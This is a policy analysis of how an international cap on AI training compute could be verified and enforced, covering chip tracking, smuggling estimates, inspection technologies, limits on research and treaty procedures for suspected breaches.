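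The best open test of satellite detection used a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and *How to Catch a GPU* concedes that the detection threshold of 10,000 H100s rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better. Infrared images help because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, although bakeries and cold stores give off heat too. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed sites.

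Electricity records are likewise better for finding large data centres than small ones. Few customers draw 10 MW around the clock, but a site with 100 H100s uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of those. The authority also needs the utility's cooperation, which a government running a secret project would prevent.

Procurement records can reveal a site before it opens. A data centre needs transformers, cooling plant and network switches as well as chips, and the companies that sell them keep invoices. Investigators can also compare two countries' customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI calls the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures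 often disagree for innocent reasons, so a gap like this is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling by itself.

The remaining source of information is people who report what they know. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had not declared to inspectors. A secret training project needs researchers as well as technicians, and their former colleagues may notice that they no longer work publicly. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, another bill introduced in 2025, would pay people who report export violations a share of the fines. Rewards and protection work less well when the violator is the informant's own government, so a treaty should require its parties to give asylum to informants from other countries.

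A treaty can also ban states from obstructing the search. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or using concealment to impede verification, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests a similar commitment for data centres. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the monitored country's help, which would matter most for countries that never sign.

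Unusual sites may defeat several detection methods at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that inspections would struggle to find underwater data centres, or others with strong operational security. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether underwater sites are detectable, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model. Underwater sites are a weak argument against a cap until someone shows that one that large can be built.

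### A site with 1,000 chips

Suppose a cap forbids training above 10^24 FLOP and someone assembles 1,000 H100s at an undeclared site. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, so 125 servers draw about 1.3 MW, and cooling brings the total to around 1.4 MW. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach the limit in about 29 days. By then the site has used less than 1,000 megawatt-hours, roughly what 90 American homes use in a year.

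The site draws about a seventh of the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Its chillers look like those of a hospital. Of the roughly 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, 3%, or about 177,000, have central chillers. A test that wrongly flagged only 1% of these buildings would still produce nearly 1,800 false leads.

The purchase of the chips is easier to notice. They would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, and a working register would give the authority 1,000 serial numbers to look for. But if inspectors count the chips at each site only once a year, someone who removes chips soon after a visit could finish the run about eleven months before the next visit. Weekly location checks would leave about three weeks to find the site and stop the run. A cap of 10^24 FLOP therefore probably needs location checks. Annual counts would be enough under a much higher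 limit, because the same 1,000 chips would take 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 79 years to reach 10^27.

### How well tracking works now

US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, are the closest thing to a trial of chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute.

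Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. For the first estimate, it added up the publicly alleged cases of diversion, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that total down for allegations that may be wrong and up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle, which gave 700,000.

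The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the list: the alleged diversion of servers made by Super Micro, an American company, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing chips turned up in a warehouse, the list would shrink by about 40%.

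Other researchers have reached similar estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Using a model, it estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk's projection started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

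The amount of rented computing power is even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be remotely using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is right, the upper figure is more than four times the compute inside China. Cloud companies could narrow the range using their billing records.

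In March 2026, US authorities charged a co-founder of Super Micro with illegally diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. He pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. In October, they arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, and accused him of using false paperwork to send servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* adds that Taiwan had indicted nine people the month before over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips.

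In one order, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100s for $7.6 million. If each server held eight chips, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips at the same price, enough for eight sites like the one in the example. Based on Epoch AI's central estimate, all the smuggled chips together would be enough for 660 such sites.

Some officials have also criticised Nvidia. Engadget reports that Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion of servers to OBON, a company in Bangkok, and that the servers allegedly went on to China. The officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 MW of data-centre space the servers needed. Nvidia disputes this, saying that a startup's growth plans in a friendly country are not a red flag and that startups use servers to raise money for data-centre space. Engadget noted in October that nobody had accused Nvidia of abetting smuggling.

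Under a cap, the authority could settle this dispute by allowing chips to be delivered only to a named site with enough power to run them. Startups would find it harder to borrow against chips they had not yet installed, but the rule seems worth that drawback because servers are easiest to divert when no site is ready for them.

Smuggling under export controls is also an imperfect guide to smuggling under a treaty. Smugglers profit because selling the chips is legal inside China, and the Chinese government has no duty to help American investigators. A treaty that China had joined would change both. But most of these smugglers were businesses seeking a profit. A government determined to break a treaty would have far more money and could order its customs officers to let the chips through.

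### How much a state could hide, and for how long

*How to Catch a GPU* uses the production figures to estimate a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI had not traced to a named owner, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which the paper takes as the limit. It concludes that actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The limit assumes that chips with known owners are where they should be, and the Megaspeed allegations suggest that some may not be.

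The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled a Chinese effort to divert chips during the year before a deal with the United States. The result is quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group. With 80% confidence, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the start of the deal without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The comment also gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which, according to another reply, is before accounting for detection. That median would be within the range only if the world had over 100 million H100-equivalents, at least five times the 20.2 million in *How to Catch a GPU*. With a stock of 20.2 million, the range would be about 20,000 to 280,000.

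If 1.5 million H100s could train together at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^27 FLOP, about the scale of GPT-6 Astra, in 19 days. But a project that size would draw more than 1,500 MW, so it would have to spread over many sites and lose some efficiency. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the group's policies competently. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

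Military use of compute is especially hard to estimate from outside. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the country's compute from demand, and allotted 45,000 H100-equivalents to surveillance, military and industrial systems combined. Its author had the least confidence in this figure, because military AI leaves almost no public trace.

There is less research on how soon anyone would discover a hidden project, but the prosecutions give some indication. Prosecutors charged Lui in October 2026 over shipments he allegedly made in 2023 and 2024. In the Super Micro case, they allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and they brought charges about ten months later. Investigators knew earlier than the public did. Epoch AI mentions a long gap between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to the buyer and the indictment. Even so, ten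 months is about ten times as long as the run in the 1,000-chip example. At that pace, investigators could punish violations of a low cap but would seldom prevent them.

### Chips from outside the registered supply chain

A register that starts at TSMC's factories would miss chips made elsewhere, though for now the quantities are small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. But 1% of a stock of 20 million would still be 200,000 H100-equivalents, so a treaty that left out Huawei's factories would do little to enforce a low limit. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a secret factory for leading chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity. That could change if a violation needed fewer or simpler chips.

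Components are a more immediate problem. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled unfinished processors and high-bandwidth memory before export controls took effect, and that TSMC helped produce more than three million advanced processor dies for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in violation of US rules. A company with such a stockpile could assemble chips long after the factories came under supervision. The register should therefore cover dies and memory as well as finished chips, starting with the first declaration.

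Consumer graphics cards are another gap. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes them from its analysis, and registering every gaming computer would be impractical. The authority could instead watch for bulk orders and for buildings that contain thousands of cards.

If the parties track all new chips, the hidden stock can only shrink, since nobody can replace the chips that fail. But better algorithms would make the remaining chips more useful. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, five-sixths of the hidden chips would have to fail or be found each year to keep the danger constant. Chips do not wear out nearly that fast, so the authority has to find most of the hidden ones in the first year or two.

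## Checking what declared data centres are running

An authority can use the register to see how many chips a data centre has and who uses them. But the same chips can answer users' questions or train a new model, and both jobs consist of the same basic arithmetic. A company can therefore account for every chip and still break the cap. Inspectors need evidence of what the chips are computing, and operators will want to provide it without handing over their models and code.

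### How often inspectors have to check

Breakout time is how long a violator needs, from the start of a breach, to finish a prohibited training run. If the owner of a declared site with 10,000 H100s stopped serving users and started training, the run would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 69 hours at 40% utilisation. Inspectors who visited once a month on a random day would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of arriving during the run.

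The worst case is a run that starts just after a check, which gives a simple rule:

longest safe interval = breakout time − time needed to analyse the data and stop the run

If the analysis takes 12 hours and cutting the power takes another 12, inspectors must check at least every 45 hours. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the run takes only seven hours, so no schedule of visits would be enough and sensors would have to report continuously.

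Customers would notice if a popular service disappeared for three days, so a violator would more likely divert some of the chips and keep the rest serving users.

| H100s diverted | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years |

Diverting a small share of a data centre's computing power to a prohibited run gives inspectors more time to catch it but makes it harder to detect. Over a year, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a prohibited run could take as little as 0.8% of that, so inspectors could account for 99% of the site's work and still miss it. If the cap were 10^25 FLOP, they could leave almost 8% unexplained without missing a prohibited run.

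*How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic and argues that checks on declared sites remain workable as the limit falls, because inspectors monitor each chip and can have the whole site shut down if doubts remain. The first reason is weak, since small errors on each of 10,000 chips can add up to a prohibited run. The second is sound. The MIRI agreement would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and Scher and Thiergart think an emergency shutdown would take less than a year to prepare. But governments would hesitate to switch off a site that hospitals and banks depend on, so they need methods that let lawful work continue.

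### Inspectors, cables and power meters

The methods below differ in what they show, what they expose and how soon they could be ready.

| Method | What it can show | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Nobody has moved chips or changed cables | The layout, and everything else if they may read the code | Now (Ansari) |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups are not training one large model together | Almost nothing about the work | Existing technology, slightly modified (Scher and Thiergart) |
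| Power and network measurements | Activity is consistent with the declared work | How busy the chips are, and possibly the data passing between them | Now for rough power estimates (Ansari) |
| Signed logs | What the operator claims the chips did | Little, if the logs stay encrypted | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Re-running samples of the work | The declared work really took place | Code, data and parameters, unless a trusted computer hides them | At least two years (Scher and Thiergart) |
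| A secure processor beside each chip | Which operations the chip performs | Only agreed answers, if the device is secure | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Functions built into the chip | The fullest record of its work | Only agreed answers, if the chip is secure | 18 months to four years, then four more to spread (Ansari) |

Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. They point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide. In a data centre, inspectors and cameras could confirm that nobody had moved servers or rewired the network. To find out what the chips were computing, inspectors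 would have to read the code, which needs no new technology but would expose the secrets that rivals most want to steal.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes accepting that exposure through "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This would be the quickest way to start, and because it is available, unfinished verification technology is a poor excuse for doing nothing. But it would also show each company's plans to employees of a rival government, so governments would probably agree to it only if they were badly frightened. Violators could also keep a secret project off the company's messaging system.

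**Slow links.** Chips that train a model together have to exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, one set of corrections is 140 gigabytes. A chip that answers users sends out text, which is tiny by comparison. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and watch them on camera without seeing the code.

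The lower the cap, the smaller the groups of chips have to be. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 and 23 days to reach 10^23, the MIRI agreement's limit on post-training. Under that agreement, the groups would need to be closer to 16 chips, and a large model may not fit on so few.

Slow links also obstruct some lawful work, such as generating video. They are becoming less effective because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that nobody has published an analysis of which connection speed would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate work. Reinforcement learning is a further problem because it spends much of its compute generating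 attempts at a task, which is the same activity as serving users. For this reason, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concludes that current prototypes based on restricting communication would probably be ineffective.

Power meters can show that a supposedly idle site is busy, but telling training apart from other work is harder. The best test figure in Ansari's survey is 95%, for software that recognised AI training across ten model designs from measurements such as power use and network traffic. The researchers tested it on data from cooperative users, and Ansari found no systematic test against people trying to disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government would willingly accept a slower training run to disguise it as something else.

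As a partial remedy, they suggest that an inspector read the code once, confirm that the chips are serving users, and record the chips' power use at the same time. After that, the inspector would only have to check that the power readings stay close to the recorded pattern. The operator would expose its code for an afternoon instead of permanently, but every new model or software update would require a new recording.

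*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the split of compute between training and serving users among the things inspectors can verify "today or in the near future". That seems right for an operator that wants to prove its honesty, but the published tests don't support the claim for a government that wants to cheat.

### Logs and repeated calculations

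Inspectors can check more directly by making the operator declare what each chip did and then repeating some of the work. During training, the operator regularly saves the model's parameters, along with the data, settings and random numbers used since the last save. It computes a short digital fingerprint of each save and sends the signed fingerprints to the inspectors straight away, so that it cannot rewrite the record later. The inspectors then pick segments between saves at random. A computer they trust repeats the calculation from the parameters saved at the start of each segment and compares the result with the next save. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers in slightly different ways.

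Sampling works well here because a violator has to account for the chip-hours used by a hidden run. Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip site hides a run of 10^24 FLOP by reporting invented work for 0.8% of the year's chip-hours. If inspectors repeat about 380 random segments and can recognise an invented one, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, 37 segments would be enough.

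Recognising an invented segment is the difficult part. Researchers have shown that an operator may be able to produce a plausible record of work it never did, and the extra tests to detect this are still being developed. A violator could also disguise hidden work as the calculations that are repeated in legitimate training to save memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues from the research institute RAND, treats both as open research problems.

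The other obstacle is agreeing on who runs the trusted computer. The operator will not send its model to a machine run by the inspectors, and the inspectors will not trust results from a machine run by the operator. Baker and colleagues propose splitting control of the building. The inspectors would supply and run the computers in an inner room, while the operator would control the outer room, block cables and radio signals, and search people as they leave. Large amounts of data could go in, but only a short answer such as "compliant" would come out.

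The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) relies on a similar arrangement, combining simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in ordinary data centres with one jointly verified data centre. It concludes that governments could have such a system within a few years if they made a serious effort. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on LessWrong, describes a draft design by the researcher Cankaya for governments that don't trust each other, but he stresses that many pieces need extensive work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* mentions pilots for checking claims such as "these chips only serve users" and "training follows the agreed code".

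### Trusted devices and functions inside chips

A trusted device could monitor the work as it happens, as an alternative to repeating it afterwards. Scher and Thiergart describe a small secure processor that sits next to an AI chip inside a sealed box. The processor could count operations, record samples of the chip's memory, or control which other chips the chip may communicate with. If someone opened the box, the device would erase its keys or disable the chip. Technicians could add these boxes to chips that companies already own.

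Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Ansari quotes a warning from the designers that strong physical security "could take several years". Both estimates could be right if the early version is easier to defeat. Baker and colleagues say accurate monitoring may need one device per chip, which would mean manufacturing about 20 million for the present stock. One device per server rack would be much cheaper but less accurate, and a low cap leaves little room for error.

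Little money has been spent so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for this type of device in 2024, and that a funder expected to give a further $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally. By comparison, a single run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion at the rental price assumed earlier. Faster progress therefore seems possible with more funding, although testing and manufacturing would still take some time.

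Functions inside the AI chip could give the most exact record. A chip that only starts with approved software could sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating which code and data it used. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit, for confidential safety tests. But Ansari wrote in April 2026 that versions for AI chips did not yet work across several chips at once, and large training runs use thousands.

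A chip could also enforce the cap by counting its own operations. The H100 already has performance counters, but engineers added them for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. A more secure proposal is to spread 10,000 tiny locks across the chip, each of which would need regular permission to keep working. They would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari found no working prototype.

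Security is the main reason for doubt. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security features of this kind made by Intel and AMD. A few years earlier, a graduate student with a laptop had defeated a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws once a chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the whole present stock would cost about $600 billion.

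Ansari therefore recommends aiming for devices that reveal tampering instead of devices that nobody can tamper with. The IAEA's seals work this way, since anyone can break one but inspectors will see that it is broken. This lower standard can be met sooner, as long as inspectors can visit often enough. The need for visits means that verification can't rely on the chips alone, which was the appeal of building the functions into them.

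Ansari rated 20 mechanisms, including some for enforcement and for tracking chips, and found that the ones most useful for a treaty tend to be the least developed. A cap that took effect in 2027 would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, slow links, power meters and logs. Governments would need to accept more intrusive access at first and could reduce it as the hardware improved.

### Combining the methods

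Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: functions in the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors for things like power, supported by repeated calculations. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each layer has to confirm that declared work is genuine and lawful, that declared sites do nothing else, and that no large hidden site exists. A violator will look for the weakest of these checks, so even five good ways of confirming declared work will miss hidden chips if nobody is looking for them.

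Made-up numbers illustrate why several layers help. If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, a violator would escape them all less than 2% of the time. But suppose the three technical layers are unfinished, and whistleblowing and interviews would fail together because a government could use the same threats to silence staff. Those two layers then count as one chance, foreign intelligence is the other, and the violator escapes a quarter of the time.

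The layers that rely on staff are the closest to ready because large projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A secret run on a site's existing machines might need far fewer people, especially if it copied a known method. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number further. They advise against developing better lie detectors for the interviews because governments could abuse them.

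Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for thousands of chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the MIRI agreement's cap. Their conclusions therefore support a cap of 10^25 FLOP or more much better than one of 10^24. They also say that violators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

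### Company secrets and military sites

The monitoring equipment could itself be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, published design, take apart a random sample of the devices to check that nothing has been added, and keep them disconnected from the internet. The operator can then limit how much information leaves the site and examine what does. However, a violator can study a published design for weaknesses, so inspectors may want to keep some tests secret.

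Military sites are harder to check. Article VII of the MIRI agreement would allow more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. Scher and colleagues include this provision because armies and intelligence agencies may own more than 16 H100-equivalents for reasons unrelated to advanced AI. But a government planning a violation would probably choose the site with the fewest foreign visitors. It would be fair to let such a site keep its work secret if it accepted stricter physical limits, such as a low ceiling on its total number of chips and no fast links between small groups of them.

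A treaty could use the breakout formula to set the ceiling on chips. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a military site with 1,000 H100s would need 290 days for a prohibited run. Inspectors who physically counted the chips every few months would therefore have a reasonable chance of noticing changes, though the count would not show what the chips were doing. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same site would need 29 days. Keeping the time at 290 days would mean lowering the ceiling to about 100 chips, which many defence ministries would refuse.

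States may refuse inspection altogether. In the LessWrong comments on *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one reader objected that a classified site would be invisible to inspectors and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. Another replied that other states could punish a refusal. However, they could do this only for sites they know about.

The MIRI agreement provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. The host state must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. No state has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. The procedure has a serious flaw, because every inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the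 Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A compute treaty should copy that rule, or at least deny the suspected state a vote.

### False alarms

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms if inspectors check often. Suppose they check each of 500 declared sites every two days, all the sites are complying, and 1% of checks wrongly suggest a violation. Inspectors would then get about 900 false alarms a year. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, so it is unclear whether 1% is realistic.

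Most alarms would have ordinary causes, such as a failed server, a software update or a weather simulation that uses power the way training does. Baker and colleagues propose responding in stages, first asking for an explanation and then examining the particular chips more closely. Inspectors could compare logs with power records and rerun the doubtful segment. Only a problem that remained after those steps would justify a temporary pause.

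But with a breakout time of 69 hours, the stages need deadlines. The treaty could provide: *If monitoring data from a declared site stop, or do not match its declared work, the operator has 12 hours to explain why. If it does not, it must switch off the affected chips until inspectors have cleared them.* At a site with 100,000 H100s, 12 hours is too long. Such a site should have slow links between its groups of chips from the start, so that nobody can use all the chips for one run during the investigation.

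An operator should be able to recover its losses if inspectors were plainly careless. Otherwise a hostile inspector could raise repeated alarms to disrupt a competitor's service.

### Verifying limits on research

The MIRI agreement would also restrict research, since better algorithms let developers train more capable models within the same compute cap. The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. A division of the agreement's technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "banned" work, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Applied research, such as work on medical diagnosis or robots for particular tasks, would remain allowed as long as it did not advance general abilities.

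American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers who had worked on restricted topics, tracking where they were employed, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors at declared sites would also help, because monitored training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

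Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Interviewing all 5,000 twice a year would be manageable, since 23 interviewers could do it if each saw two people a day for 220 working days. Interviewing the top conferences' roughly 70,000 attendees at the same rate would take about 320 interviewers. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and no government could interview them all.

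Staff numbers are easier to check than research itself, since a researcher with a promising idea may tell no one. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could develop a different approach to AI. The 16 H100s that anyone may own without monitoring are enough for many small experiments. Verification could therefore show that the big laboratories had stopped their research without ruling out that others were continuing it.

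The civil liberties objection is at least as serious. The agreement would punish people for ideas and lectures as well as for dangerous machines, and officials could change the list of forbidden topics. Nobody can be sure in advance which mathematical result will "materially advance toward" superintelligence. If banned research were a crime, the Fifth Amendment would also limit interviews in the United States, because researchers could refuse to answer questions that could expose them to prosecution. Officials could hardly treat every refusal as proof.

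Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They mainly reply that the alternative leads to wider surveillance. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, work that now takes 16 H100s will need only one in about two and a half years, and eventually a home computer will be enough. Governments would then have to monitor private computers or give up the cap. They also think that narrow definitions, control by several governments and public reporting could limit abuse.

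Nuclear secrecy has been cited as a precedent for restricting AI research. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is written down, even by a private citizen. But such rules can fail. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Knowledge of AI is already in textbooks and on millions of computers. A more encouraging precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They cooperated because many of them were concerned about the experiments, and AI researchers would have to share a similar concern about their own work.

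The argument about home computers is strong, but it supports a research ban only to the extent that the ban works. Ending public funding and open publication would probably slow progress a good deal, since researchers build on one another's results, and would be far less intrusive than interviewing people about their thoughts. A drafter who wants research limits could start with these measures and protect individuals with a clear rule: *No one commits an offence by doing research that the authority had not specifically listed as banned at least 30 days earlier.* The list would sometimes miss new ideas, so the yearly review would still have to lower the cap as algorithms improved.

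## Responding when a state or company breaks the limit

Inspectors can find signs of a prohibited training run, but they cannot stop it. Ansari points out that the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, works with its members' consent and has no enforcement power, and an equivalent agency for AI would face the same constraint. Governments have to judge the evidence and act on it, and a large cluster can finish a run while they are still discussing how to respond.

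### A suspected breach, day by day

In the earlier example, 1,000 H100s at an undeclared site need 29 days to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how the case would proceed under the MIRI agreement if a foreign government received a credible tip on the tenth day and the accused state used all the time it was allowed.

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed | Day of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
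| Request for clarification | Any party | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | 15 |
| Challenge inspection | Executive Council, by consensus | None set for the vote, then 24 hours for access | 16 at the earliest |
| Finding of a violation | Executive Council | None set | Unknown |
| Order to restrict AI work or surrender chips | Executive Council | None set | Unknown |
| Sanctions | The council calls for them and governments impose them | None set | Unknown |

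If the council votes at once, inspectors arrive with 13 days to spare. A party with good evidence can also skip the letter and request an inspection on the tenth day. But with 10,000 H100s, the run would take 69 hours and end before the explanation was due.

Scher and colleagues chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten, and they concede that even five may be too long. Their 24-hour limit for access is also shorter than the convention's, which lets a state keep a challenge inspection team outside the suspected site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country.

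A guilty state could also delay an inspection indefinitely by rejecting one inspector after another, because both the accuser and the accused must approve the team. States should instead have to object when an inspector joins the standing list, before anyone has accused them. Governments may also hesitate to request an inspection. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no party requested a challenge inspection, although several publicly accused others of cheating.

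A drafter can gain more time by stopping the run first and investigating afterwards. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, a party that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the agency's approval. That works if the party is honest. The same draft lets the agency's Director-General change the compute limits for 30 days without a vote when waiting would be dangerous. A similar emergency power could cover single sites: *The Director-General may order any site to shut down for up to 14 days on credible evidence of a breach. The Council may lift the order by a two-thirds vote.*

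At an undeclared site, inspectors only need to count the chips to make a finding of fact. If the state refuses to let them in, the treaty can provide that a violation is presumed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear inspectors already treat refusal this way.

Evidence from a declared site will often be less clear. If the staged checks described earlier leave doubt, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter a state from dividing one large violation into several doubtful incidents, none serious enough to punish. A state that lost a tenth of its chip deliveries after each unexplained incident would have less to gain from that strategy. The penalty would also fall on honest states that keep bad records, so the treaty should restore the lost deliveries if the state later clears itself.

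### A company that defies a willing government

When a company breaks the cap, its government can, if willing, stop it within hours. Police can enter the building, and as *How to Catch a GPU* notes, someone can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. The domestic stop orders and prison terms described earlier then apply. Other governments mainly need to pass on what they know and check the result.

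A government that secretly backs a company will claim to have known nothing, and investigators may never find out what its ministers knew. The treaty should therefore judge the government by what it does after receiving notice: *A Party is not responsible for a private run if, within 24 hours of learning of it, the Party halts the run, admits inspectors and secures every copy of the model it can find. It must also prosecute those responsible.* A government that misses the deadline would face the same measures as one that ordered the run.

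The Montreal Protocol offers a good example of a government correcting violations by its own companies. The treaty banned production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, from 2010. In May 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. A campaign group soon traced the gas to Chinese foam makers, and a 2019 study attributed 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories, and global emissions had fallen sharply by the end of 2019, less than two years after the scientists' report.

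The protocol's parties have also been patient with a state that admitted a breach. Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending production of several ozone-depleting gases. The parties restricted its exports, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. A compute treaty could be as patient with late registration of old chips. It could not be as patient with prohibited training runs, because a state that needs five more years to comply can train hundreds of models in that time.

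### When the state itself is responsible

The record is worse when a government wants to break the rules.

| Case | Breach or finding | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Secret uranium enrichment during the 1980s | Inspectors with wide powers arrived in May 1991, after the Gulf War | Most of a decade |
| North Korea, nuclear | The IAEA found it in breach in April 1993 | The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in October 2006 | 13 and a half years |
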